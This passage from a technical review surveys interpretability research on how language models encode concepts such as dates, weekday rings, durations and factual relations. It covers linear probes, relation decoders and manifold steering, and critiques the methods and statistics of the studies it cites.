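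Depth helps when the targets have more parallel structure than the inputs. In the same example, a linear network with six hidden layers would reach 0.88 in its last hidden layer. If the starting weights are very small, abstraction can stay near 1 for a long time before it falls to its final value, so a researcher who compares checkpoints could see offsets become less parallel with more training.

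These solutions assume that the output weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept. Yang and colleagues extended the theory to very wide two-layer networks with two kinds of non-linear function, and proved that neither function can make positively aligned offsets more parallel. Both functions generally make them less parallel.

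They tested this idea in Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model, by temporarily removing the non-linear step from the MLP just before the activations they read. Offsets became more parallel for all 18 translation concepts, such as English to Spanish, but probe accuracy on new examples rose by only about one percentage point on average. Gemma's non-linear function isn't one of the two covered by the proof, so the experiment supports the general idea more than the theorem.

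### Frequent pairs and linear relations

Some relations don't become linear even in models that have learned the facts. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared factual relations, such as country–largest city, with counts from the models' training data. For each relation, they built a relation decoder, a linear map from the subject's activation to the object's. They used this map to edit the subject's activation and measured how often the model switched to the intended object, a score they call causality.

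Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects and 0.59 for that of the objects. Above a certain average number of co-occurrences per pair, the mean score exceeded 0.9:

| Model | Approximate co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 |

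In the OLMo models, the thresholds held at every training stage the researchers checked, so a common relation could become linear very early. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that. The thresholds are averages over whole relations, and some relations became linear below them.

At the other extreme, stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times per pair. OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. So a failed linear map is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a relation, especially a rare one. Merullo and colleagues counted co-occurrences without changing them, so the apparent effect of frequency may come from something else, such as the variety of sentences in which a pair appears. Training matched models on text with extra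 star–constellation pairs would test this directly.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how facts could take a linear form even without helpful statistics. In their setting, each of *N* subjects has one randomly assigned answer for each of *R* relations. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store all *NR* facts by making each subject's vector a sum of *R* answer vectors, one per relation. Given a relation, the MLP lets through the matching part of the sum and blocks the rest.

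The vectors need a number of dimensions proportional to *R* log *N*, where *R* is the number of relations and *N* is the number of subjects. Going from a thousand subjects to a million therefore adds only as many dimensions as doubling the number of relations. If the MLP instead worked as a lookup table, its width would have to grow with the number of facts.

Small transformers trained on such facts learned vectors that were approximately sums of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues also froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded an entirely new set of facts. The MLP retrieved the new answers, which is good evidence that it had learned to select answers rather than memorise them.

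The theory assumes that every subject is a single token and that no two subjects share an answer to the same relation. Many real facts don't fit these assumptions, since names can span several tokens and many stars share a constellation. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for these longer names, the sum may form in a middle layer instead. Their theory also doesn't explain the frequency thresholds, because a linear map could read any stored answer from such a sum, however rare the fact. The constellation result suggests that OLMo-7B stores or retrieves at least some rare facts in another way.

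## Temporal categories: dates, cycles, durations and order

The statistics of ordinary text suggest that a model should place years along an open curve and months around a ring. Tests on models mostly match this prediction, but the results depend on the date format and on which shape researchers look for. Researchers have studied durations and the order of events less, and the evidence is harder to interpret.

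### Year directions and date formats

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that linear probes could recover years from a language model's activations, such as the year a historical figure died. Heinzerling and Inui published work on birth years in 2024. Most such studies used only one language and one date format.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for year directions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. They computed an average activation *h* for each year from 1990 to 2024, using three date formats. They defined the direction of time as the mean of the yearly steps *h*₁₉₉₁ − *h*₁₉₉₀, *h*₁₉₉₂ − *h*₁₉₉₁ and so on. The middle years cancel, leaving (*h*₂₀₂₄ − *h*₁₉₉₀)/34, so the direction depends only on the first and last years and would be the same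 if the years between them were shuffled.

A linear regression that predicts the year from the activation gives better evidence. Bhatia and colleagues use the term *temporal linearity* for its *R*², the share of the variation in years that the regression explains. An activation has far more coordinates than there are years here, so *R*² is informative only for years left out of the fit.

On 15,000 questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events, models with higher temporal linearity tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The link was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34), and almost absent in Hausa (0.10).

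The linearity of years generally predicted accuracy better than that of months or days. This difference may be due more to the measure than to the models. If a model placed the 12 months evenly around a flat ring, a linear regression predicting the month number could reach an *R*² of only 0.63, because December and January are neighbours on the ring but 11 apart in number. A model can therefore encode months in a very orderly way and still score low on linearity.

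In Hausa and Arabic, the way the model splits a date into tokens predicted accuracy better than linearity did. Gemma 3's tokenizer, for example, splits "2034" into four digits and the Hausa month name "Oktoba" into three pieces. Bhatia and colleagues scored this fragmentation from 0 to 1, with weights fitted to people's judgements of how bad each kind of split was. "Oktoba 10, 2034" scored 0.78, and a German version scored 0.50. On date arithmetic, the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English.

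A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models showed the same split. In the two languages with less training text, fragmentation was the stronger predictor, with a standardised coefficient of −0.126. In the other three languages, linearity was stronger, with a coefficient of 0.087 compared with 0.009 for fragmentation.

All this evidence is correlational, and two languages are too few to represent every language with little training text. Some scores are also odd. GPT-4o got 71.3% right in Arabic but 54.3% in English, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 averaged 16.8% while the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 41.5%. Something besides knowledge of dates, perhaps the way the models phrased their answers, probably affected the results.

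Date formats matter when looking for a year direction. If the tokenizer splits a year into digits, no single token contains the whole year, so it is safer to use activations from the last token of the date than from the first. A direction found with "2023-07-03" should also work on "3 July 2023". If it doesn't, it may encode the format or the digits instead of the year.

### Weekday and month circles

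Two directions are enough to describe a ring, so Engels and colleagues needed a rule for when to count it as one two-dimensional feature instead of two separate features. They call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and two dog breeds never occur together in one dog. They call all other features *irreducible*.

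A ring passes this test because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows down the other, whichever way the axes are rotated. For example, if a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 1, its second must be 0.

Real activations never fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The *separability index* is the smallest amount of information that one part gives about the other across all rotations. The *mixture index* is the largest share of points for which some weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, is close to zero. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

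As an example of the second score, suppose the seven days are equally common. If they lie evenly around a ring, a narrow band across the ring can contain at most two of them (29%). If each day instead has its own perpendicular axis, six of the seven days (86%) have the value zero on any one of these axes.

To find irreducible features without choosing a category first, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each activation from a few learned directions. When activations form a ring, the autoencoder tends to learn many directions, each pointing at a different part of the ring. Two directions could span the ring, but most points would then need both, and training penalises using many directions at once. Neighbouring directions are similar, so the researchers grouped directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting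 shapes.

In GPT-2, this method found rings for the days of the week and the months, and a similar curve for the years of the 20th century. When the researchers ranked 1,000 groups by the two scores, days came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. In Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, the method found days and months. The rings usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the learned directions were active. The radius of the ring changed with this strength, so the full shape was closer to a cone. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

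### Four days after Monday

A ring is useful because moving forward in the week is the same as rotating. If Monday is at 0 degrees, each later day is another 360/7, or 51.4, degrees round:

| Day | Angle | First coordinate (cosine) | Second coordinate (sine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
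| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

"Four days after" is a rotation of 4 × 51.4, or 205.7, degrees. It takes Monday to Friday. It takes Saturday to 462.9 degrees, which is the same as 102.9 degrees, or Wednesday. The week wraps round without any extra rule. If *a* is the starting angle and *b* the rotation, the new coordinates are

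(cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*)

The first coordinate of the answer depends on both coordinates of the starting day. A model that kept only the first coordinate couldn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. It couldn't add four days either, because Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate but lead to different answers, Saturday and Thursday. Tilting the axis by 13 degrees would give every day its own value, but Monday and Tuesday would be only 0.19 apart, while Tuesday and Wednesday would be 0.78 apart.

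Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the ring on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both rings but can't use them for this task. It got 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, about as many as it would by guessing.

For the intervention, they reduced the activations at the weekday token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the ideal positions in the table. To change Monday to Thursday, they wrote Thursday's ideal position into the activation and set everything outside the ring to its average over all the prompts. They copied nothing from a prompt that contained "Thursday", so other differences between the prompts could not explain the effect.

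In the early layers of both models, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Thursday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 because by then the model had copied the weekday to the last token.

The researchers also moved the activation to points on a grid inside and outside the ring and recorded Mistral's top answer at each. The answer depended mainly on the angle, which is reassuring because the days also differ by angle. This test resembles the check for parasite features that Sutter and colleagues later used.

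In Mistral's layer 8, they repeated the intervention with the plane the sparse autoencoder had found. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a negative number means the model preferred the new answer. The average was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with a plane fitted to the prompts. But when they applied each plane two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32, while the fitted plane gave 0.03. The autoencoder's plane, which was found without labels, seems to have been less specific to one layer.

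These experiments show that the models start from the angle of the weekday, but not that they then carry out the rotation above, which is one of several ways to compute the answer. Small networks trained only on modular addition have learned at least two methods, both of which use circles.

In most of these plots, the days sit at seven separate points on the ring. Engels and colleagues also gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases shifted towards the previous day and the late ones towards the next, which suggests that the model can also represent times between those points.

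### Durations on a logarithmic scale

Gupta and Shenk (2026), in *Time in the Residual Stream*, studied temporal horizon, their term for the time until an event happens. They tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on sentences about someone waiting for an event, such as the birth of a child. Each sentence came in ten versions that differed only in the time phrase, from "tomorrow" to "in five hundred years".

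For each layer, they averaged the final-token activations for each horizon. They then measured how far each average lay along the direction of a linear probe trained to separate short horizons from long ones. These positions fitted a simple formula well:

position = *a* × log(days) + *b*

The average *R*² across layers ranged from 0.905 in Pythia 12B to 0.954 in Qwen3 14B. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios span equal distances, so the step from one day to one week should be almost three times as long as the step from 50 to 100 years, although the second step covers about 3,000 times as many days.

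In the training sentences with explicit time phrases, "in five years" and "in fifty years" both counted as long, so the probe's training did not put the ten horizons in this order. But each horizon had only one phrase, so the positions may partly reflect the phrases themselves. A stronger test would use several phrases for each horizon, such as "in six months" and "in 26 weeks", and check that they have the same position.

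Gupta and Shenk compared the logarithmic line with four other curves using AIC, a score that rewards a close fit and charges for each extra parameter. They treated a difference of more than 6 as decisive:

| Rival curve | Extra parameters | AIC relative to the logarithmic line (positive favours the line) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in rank order (1st, 2nd, 3rd …) | 0 | +2.6 to +4.8 |
| Power of the number of days | 1 | about +2.0 |
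| S-shaped curve in log(days) | 2 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
| Two straight segments in log(days) | 2 | −10.7 to −19.6 |

The first row matters most for the claim that models encode the *size* of a horizon and not just its place in a sequence. The logarithm does better than the rank, but not decisively. The test could hardly have separated the two, because the ten horizons are almost evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so their ranks and logarithms have a correlation of 0.995. Unevenly spaced horizons, such as one, two, three and 400 days, would make the two much easier to separate.

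The power curve fits as well as the logarithm, but only because its fitted exponent is close to zero, where a power curve approaches a logarithm. The entire difference in AIC comes from the penalty for the power curve's extra parameter.

The last two curves fit better than the logarithm by the paper's own threshold. Gupta and Shenk left them out of the main comparison because they treat both as the same logarithmic rule with a bend where the scale flattens, at horizons of several centuries. AIC also tends to favour flexible curves with only ten points, and the usual small-sample correction would substantially reduce both curves' advantage. The results support a scale that compresses long horizons roughly like a logarithm, but they don't establish an exact law.

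Years may show a similar compression. Gupta and Shenk cite a 2025 study in which language models' similarity judgements between years were logarithmically compressed around a reference year. That fits Modell and colleagues' finding that the representations of years in GPT-2 were spaced by the logarithm of their distance from 2019.

### Heads that encode a horizon and heads that use it

A second dataset had sentences with no time words. "The household is covering seasonal utility costs" represented a short horizon, and "The household is developing a tax-optimized estate plan" a long one. At the best layer, probes reached about 99% accuracy both on these sentences and on sentences with explicit time phrases such as "this afternoon". In all seven models, the best layer came later for the sentences without time words, as one would expect if the model first has to work out how long the activity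 takes.

A model could again perform poorly even when its probe was accurate. Pythia 12B's probe reached 99.0% on the explicit sentences, but the model itself labelled only 62.7% of them correctly as short or long.

Gupta and Shenk then ranked every attention head by the accuracy of a probe on its output, and again by the effect of replacing its output in a short-horizon run with its output from a long-horizon run. On the explicit sentences, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.04 to 0.31. The top ten heads in each ranking had no overlap in six of the seven models and shared one head in the seventh.

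This result means that probe accuracy is a poor way to choose which heads to study or edit. It doesn't show that the heads with the largest effects lack information about the horizon. The median head had a probe accuracy of 93 to 98%, so someone who probed only one head would have taken almost any of them for a "time head". Most of the causal effect came from the MLPs, except in Gemma 2 2B.

Gupta and Shenk also patched a single direction in the residual stream, the difference between the centroids for long and short horizons. In the early layers of Pythia and Gemma 2, this reproduced much of the effect of patching the whole activation, but it reproduced less in later layers. The other models showed no consistent trend. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction had almost no effect at any layer, although that model had one of the best logarithmic fits, with an *R*² of 0.953. They could not tell whether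 Llama uses a different direction or the experiment was faulty, so they recommend repeating it.

### The order of events

A model can answer many questions about order by comparing dates or times. Tiblias and colleagues wrote texts in which three people do something at different times, followed by a cue such as "It is now 19:37. The last person who napped is". They used supervised scaling to compare how well lines, circles, clusters and other shapes fit the model's activations at several tokens.

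The best-fitting shapes were similar in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and they matched the category. For example, categories of time that repeat tended to form rings. The shapes also changed with the question. When Tiblias and colleagues kept the same birthdays but asked who was born in spring instead of who was oldest, the shape at the end of the prompt changed.

A model has good reason to change the shape. On a calendar ring, 31 December and 1 January are neighbours, which suits a question about the weather. Within a single year, though, they are the last and first dates, and a ring alone doesn't show which came first. To order them, the model has to cut the ring somewhere or compare the dates in another way. For a question about seasons, four clusters would be enough.

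Adding noise to the subspaces that supervised scaling found made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use those subspaces, but weaker evidence about the shapes, because noise would damage clusters as much as a ring.

Networks also have to track word order. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work showing that GPT-2's learned vectors for positions in a text form a helix. Models can also represent the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve. Recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and store what they have read in a single vector, can encode order differently. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts and colleagues trained such networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks encoded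 each token's position in the magnitude of its representation rather than in a separate direction.

A two-letter example shows how this can work. Let A be the vector (1, 0) and B the vector (0, 1), and add the first letter at full size and the second at one-tenth:

| Sequence | Stored vector |
|---|---|
| AA | (1.1, 0) |
| AB | (1, 0.1) |
| BA | (0.1, 1) |
| BB | (0, 1.1) |

The four vectors are all different, so the network loses no information. A linear probe can read the first letter by checking which coordinate is larger, but it can't read the second. The vectors lie along a straight line in the order of the table, and their second letters are A, B, A, B. No single cut-off separates the As from the Bs, so the best linear probe gets three of the four right. To read the second letter, the network has to identify the first, subtract its contribution, and read what remains.

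Steering also works differently here. Changing the first letter from B to A adds (1, −1), and changing the second adds (0.1, −0.1). These changes differ only in length, so no set of directions can belong to one position alone. This is one of the clearest counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis, but its scope is limited, since Csordás and colleagues found linear encodings in their larger networks. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for each token, so there is less need to pack a whole sequence into one.

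### Steering along a curve

If the values of a category lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the curve. Suppose we steer a model in a straight line from Monday to Thursday on the ring of days. The midpoint is only 0.22 radii from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 radii from each of the seven days, so the activation no longer clearly represents any day. Halfway along the ring itself, the activation would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

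Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, developed a way to follow the curve. They tested it in Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For weekdays, it works like this:

1. Run the model on all 49 questions and record the activation at the last token in layer 28. Use principal components to reduce it to 64 dimensions.
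2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. This gives seven centroids, one for each day.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve through the centroids, using a cubic spline. Every point on the curve has a coordinate *u*, which for weekdays is an angle.
4. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, move *u* from one to the other through 50 points. At each point, replace the 64 components of the model's activation with those of the curve, and leave the rest of the activation as it was.
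5. Let the model finish its computation and record the probability of each day.

Linear steering instead uses the points (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁, where *h*₀ and *h*₁ are the two centroids and *t* goes from 0 to 1. The most likely answer passed through the days in order with manifold steering, but tended to skip the days in between with linear steering.

The researchers also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. They averaged the output probabilities for each correct answer and measured the distance between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* as

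*d* = ‖√*p* − √*q*‖ / √2

This is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. They then compared distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between activations, along the activation curve and in a straight line:

| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
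| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look. A distance along a curve is the sum of many small steps, so it depends mostly on how many values lie in between. Even if the vectors for the 91 ages from 10 to 100 were at right angles to one another, with no trace of their order, distances along a curve that a researcher drew through them in order of age would still grow steadily with the difference in age. Distances along the curve for the outputs would too, so the two sets of distances would correlate almost perfectly. This matters less for weekdays and months, because the researchers took the order from the angles of the activations instead of supplying it themselves.

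The steering results test the idea more directly. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from the output curve as steering moved them from one value to another. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with linear steering. For ages, it was 5.21 with manifold steering and 13.49 with linear steering. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far with linear steering.

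Part of this gap may come from how much of the activation each method replaced, rather than from curvature. Manifold steering replaced only 64 components and kept the rest from the original prompt. Linear steering replaced the entire activation with a mixture of two averages, which removes much more information. A fair comparison would restrict linear steering to the same 64 components.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers started from the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs in turn. The search began on the straight line between two centroids, in 32 of the 64 dimensions, but moved towards the activation curve. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that curve, the paths it found scored 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For months the scores were 0.75 and 0.32, for letters 0.78 and 0.23,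 and for ages 0.47 and 0.24.

Layer 28 is close to the end of this 32-layer model, and the activations there already represent the answer, so some agreement between activations and output probabilities is unsurprising. Steering along the curve of an intermediate quantity that the model still has to use would be more informative, and Wurgaft and colleagues identify this as future work.

In the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they also separated the weekday questions by the number of days to add. Sums with 1 to 5, 6 to 10, 11 to 15 and 16 to 20 days each formed a separate ring, and together the rings resembled a bent cylinder. The model was less certain about the larger sums. Steering around a ring changed the day, while steering to a ring for larger sums made the answer less certain. Steering in a straight line between two days on the same ring could change both the day and the certainty.

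### When the curvature matters

Gupta and Shenk repeated the comparison for time horizons and got a different result. They tested seven models on two kinds of sentence, making 14 cases. In nine cases, linear and manifold steering never differed by more than 0.0005. Manifold steering did better in three others, most clearly in Gemma 2 2B on sentences without time words, and linear steering did slightly better in the remaining two. They concluded that linear steering should be the default for time horizons.

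However, the horizon curve was on average 3 to 6 times as long as the straight line between its ends, depending on the model and the depth. Some of that length may come from the ten different phrases, each of which would shift the activations in its own direction.

The more likely reason for the different result is that the two studies measured outputs differently. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the probability of every weekday, so a bad path could show up as the wrong day. Gupta and Shenk passed the steered activation through the remaining layers and applied a probe with only two answers, short and long. With two answers, all possible outputs lie on a single line from "certainly short" to "certainly long", so any path between the two ends stays on that line, however strange the activations are along the way.

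This result therefore supports using linear steering to switch a model from short horizons to long ones. It doesn't show that steering to a point halfway along the straight line makes the model plan for a year rather than a day or a century. Testing this would require asking the steered model when the event will happen and comparing its answer with all ten horizons.

Curvature also matters less over short distances. On the weekday ring, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, compared with 0.22 for Monday to Thursday. Linear steering is a reasonable first choice for neighbouring values, or when only the start and end values matter. If the values in between matter and the curve bends strongly, it is worth fitting the curve and checking that the model's answers pass through those values in order.

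## Relational categories: relation types, hierarchies and bindings

Dates and durations have an order that researchers can look for in a model's activations. Relations such as capital-of have no such order, and experiments on them address three separate problems. The first is how a model that learned in training that Rome is the capital of Italy gets from one name to the other. The second is whether the layout of its activations reflects hierarchies it has learned, such as a dolphin being a kind of mammal. The third is how the model keeps track of facts that appear only in the prompt, for example that an invented Ana lives in Lima and an invented Ben lives in Cairo.

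### Relation decoders

A relation decoder combines a linear map *W* with a constant *b*:

object ≈ *W* · subject + *b*

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a map could replace most of a model's computation. The subject's activation *s* comes from the last token of its name, partway through the model. The object's activation *f*(*s*) is the final activation, which the model uses to pick its next word.

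Hernandez and colleagues needed only eight facts to build each decoder. For each example subject *s*ᵢ, they computed the Jacobian *J*ᵢ, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each number of the final activation for a small change in each number of *s*ᵢ. They then took two averages over the eight examples:

*W* = average of *J*ᵢ

*b* = average of *f*(*s*ᵢ) − *J*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

With these values, the decoder's output for a new subject *s* is the average of *f*(*s*ᵢ) + *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ). It starts from the typical final activation for the relation and corrects for how the new subject differs from the examples. This correction is too small, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied *W* by a constant greater than 1. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that without this scaling, the typical activation dominates and the decoder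 gives much the same answer for every subject.

The main score is *faithfulness*, the percentage of new subjects for which the decoder and the full model choose the same next word, so it measures agreement with the model rather than factual accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues also used the inverse of *W* to calculate the edits for the causality score. Merullo and colleagues later compared this causality score with co-occurrence counts.

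In GPT-J, a language model from 2021, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of 47 relations. It was low for others, including company–CEO, even though the test used only facts that the model got right. Adding a single offset to the subject's activation, as in the word-analogy experiments, matched the model much less often, so a relation is usually more than a fixed offset. For relations between word forms, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that *W* alone, without the constant, works nearly as well as the full formula.

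Faithfulness checks only the first token of the answer, which may be uninformative. For the relation between people and their universities, Rohweder and colleagues found that the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A decoder that ignored the person and always produced "University" would score 59%. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by having the model write the whole name. They trained a linear map on 50 landmarks and their countries, and 74% of the country names it produced for new landmarks were exactly right.

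### Why some relations decode better than others

Rohweder and colleagues found the same wide spread in a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, where decoder faithfulness was 87.5% for country–capital and 7.5% for person–father. Co-occurrence counts predict some of this spread, but the researchers could predict much of it without using the relation.

They put each subject into the same neutral prompt, such as "Russia is known for", and averaged slopes over other subjects of the same type. They then applied the averaged slopes to the subject's activation to rank the words the model might produce about it. For Russia, these might include "vodka" and "Kremlin". Finally, they checked how high the model's answer for each relation appeared in this ranking. Across 28 relations, the typical rank correlated with faithfulness at 0.74.

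This suggests that a decoder works well when the answer is prominent in the subject's activation before anyone asks about the relation. France brings Paris to mind, but few people are known mainly for their father's name. The number of possible answers also matters. The decoder for the gender of a first name did much better than the ranking predicted because it only had to choose between two answers. The decoders for fathers, mothers and CEOs, which had hundreds of possible answers, did much worse. Rohweder and colleagues chose each decoder's settings using the same subjects they scored it on, so the faithfulness figures are probably a little high.

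### One decoder for several relations

If a decoder captures the relation it was built from, it should fail on other relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) by applying every decoder to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the decoder's output against the true object instead of the model's own answer, though they also call this score faithfulness.

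Most of the decoders for the original 47 relations worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations, some of which overlapped by design. The decoders for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were almost interchangeable, with scores around 0.65. The occupation decoder did better on characteristics than the characteristic decoder itself. Relations whose answer was a country formed another group, and antonyms of nouns and adjectives formed a third. When two relations had no property in common, the decoder for one scored zero on the other.

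Some overlaps had little to do with meaning. The decoder for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because "taller" and "tallest" begin with the same token as "tall". Another group of decoders mostly copied part of the subject, which works for theorems named after mathematicians because the answer is in the name.

Christ and colleagues concluded that the decoders extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", rather than distinct relations. Their results are good evidence that a decoder can work on many types of subject, but weaker evidence that decoders don't distinguish between relations, because most of the overlapping relations never give different answers for the same subject. A landmark and a dish each have one obvious country, so a "country of X" decoder gives the right answer for both without distinguishing the relations. Testing this requires subjects with two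 different answers, such as a fruit whose inside and outside differ in colour. The decoders for those two colours did about equally well when swapped, but both scored only around 0.3. A sharper test would use people who were born in one country and live in another, and check whether the birthplace decoder ever returns the country of residence.

### Compressing the decoders

If decoders share properties, a small number of parts should be enough to build them all. A decoder for GPT-J has a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 16.8 million numbers, so 47 decoders need about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single network that takes two inputs, the subject's activation and a vector for the relation. One network of the kind they tried works as follows:

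1. It reduces the subject's activation to 100 numbers and the relation's vector to 8.
2. It multiplies every subject number by every relation number and takes 100 weighted sums of the products, using a 100 × 8 × 100 block of weights.
3. It expands the 100 sums into a 4,096-number activation for the object.

A network of this size has about 932,000 weights. Networks with fewer than a million weights scored higher on the 47 relations than the separate decoders, which averaged 0.41. But the comparison is uneven because Christ and colleagues trained the networks directly on the true answers, while each separate decoder came from eight examples.

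On unseen facts, which are a more informative test, the networks' decoders averaged 0.42 across the 79 relations, compared with 0.30 for always giving each relation's most common answer. They beat this baseline on 49 relations, tied on 8 and did worse on 22. Much of the compressed decoders' apparent accuracy therefore comes from favoring common answers.

Shared properties can't explain all of the compression, since the original 47 relations overlap little but still compress well. The networks could also produce a decoder for a relation they had never seen, but only if it was so close to a familiar one that the two decoders were interchangeable. The exception was arithmetic, where networks trained on relations such as "number plus 6" averaged 0.96 on unseen ones. Arithmetic relations have a regular order that the networks could use.

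### A direct test of relational linearity

A linear map may exist even when the decoder is weak, because averaging eight sets of slopes is a crude way to find one. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained the map directly. They asked a model a question about a sentence, such as whether its tense was past, present or future, and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the model's activation for the sentence without the question. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the model's.

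In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the probe matched the model's answers about tense and truth with F1 scores above 0.90 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score of at most 1). For naming a sentence's language, the probe scored 0.98 in Llama but 0.62 in Gemma. Jacobian decoders came close to the probe only for truth, so a Jacobian decoder's poor performance is quite weak evidence against a linear encoding.

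Valer and colleagues also guarded against probes that succeed by ignoring the sentence. This was possible when Gemma was asked whether a sentence was subjective, because it gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence. Rewording the question about truth from "true or false" to "valid or invalid" made little difference in Llama but changed Gemma's scores substantially, especially in early layers. Each of the four questions has only 2 to 20 possible answers, so they are closer to classifying sentences than to recalling a country's capital or a person's father.

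### Parents and children at right angles

"Is a kind of" differs from capital-of because it holds at several levels. A dolphin is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and whatever is true of all animals must be true of dolphins. Park et al. proposed a geometry for this in the vectors that a model stores for the tokens in its vocabulary. The vector for a parent category should be at right angles to the difference between a child category and the parent:

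animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1, 0) and "bird" is (1, 0, 1). The differences from "animal" are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), both at right angles to it. Moving from "mammal" to "bird" therefore leaves the component along "animal" at 1, as it should, since both are animals. The categories under one parent form the corners of a polytope, such as a triangle for three categories.

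Before measuring angles, Park et al. *whiten* the vectors. They subtract the average vocabulary vector, then stretch and rotate the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. They found the predicted right angles in the language model Gemma 2B for categories from WordNet, a large database of word meanings.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost anything passes this test. They invented categories of unrelated words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and ran the original code on them. They found right angles and polytopes in these categories too, and also in animal categories when they replaced the model's trained vocabulary vectors with random numbers. Words for joy were also at right angles to sadness, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

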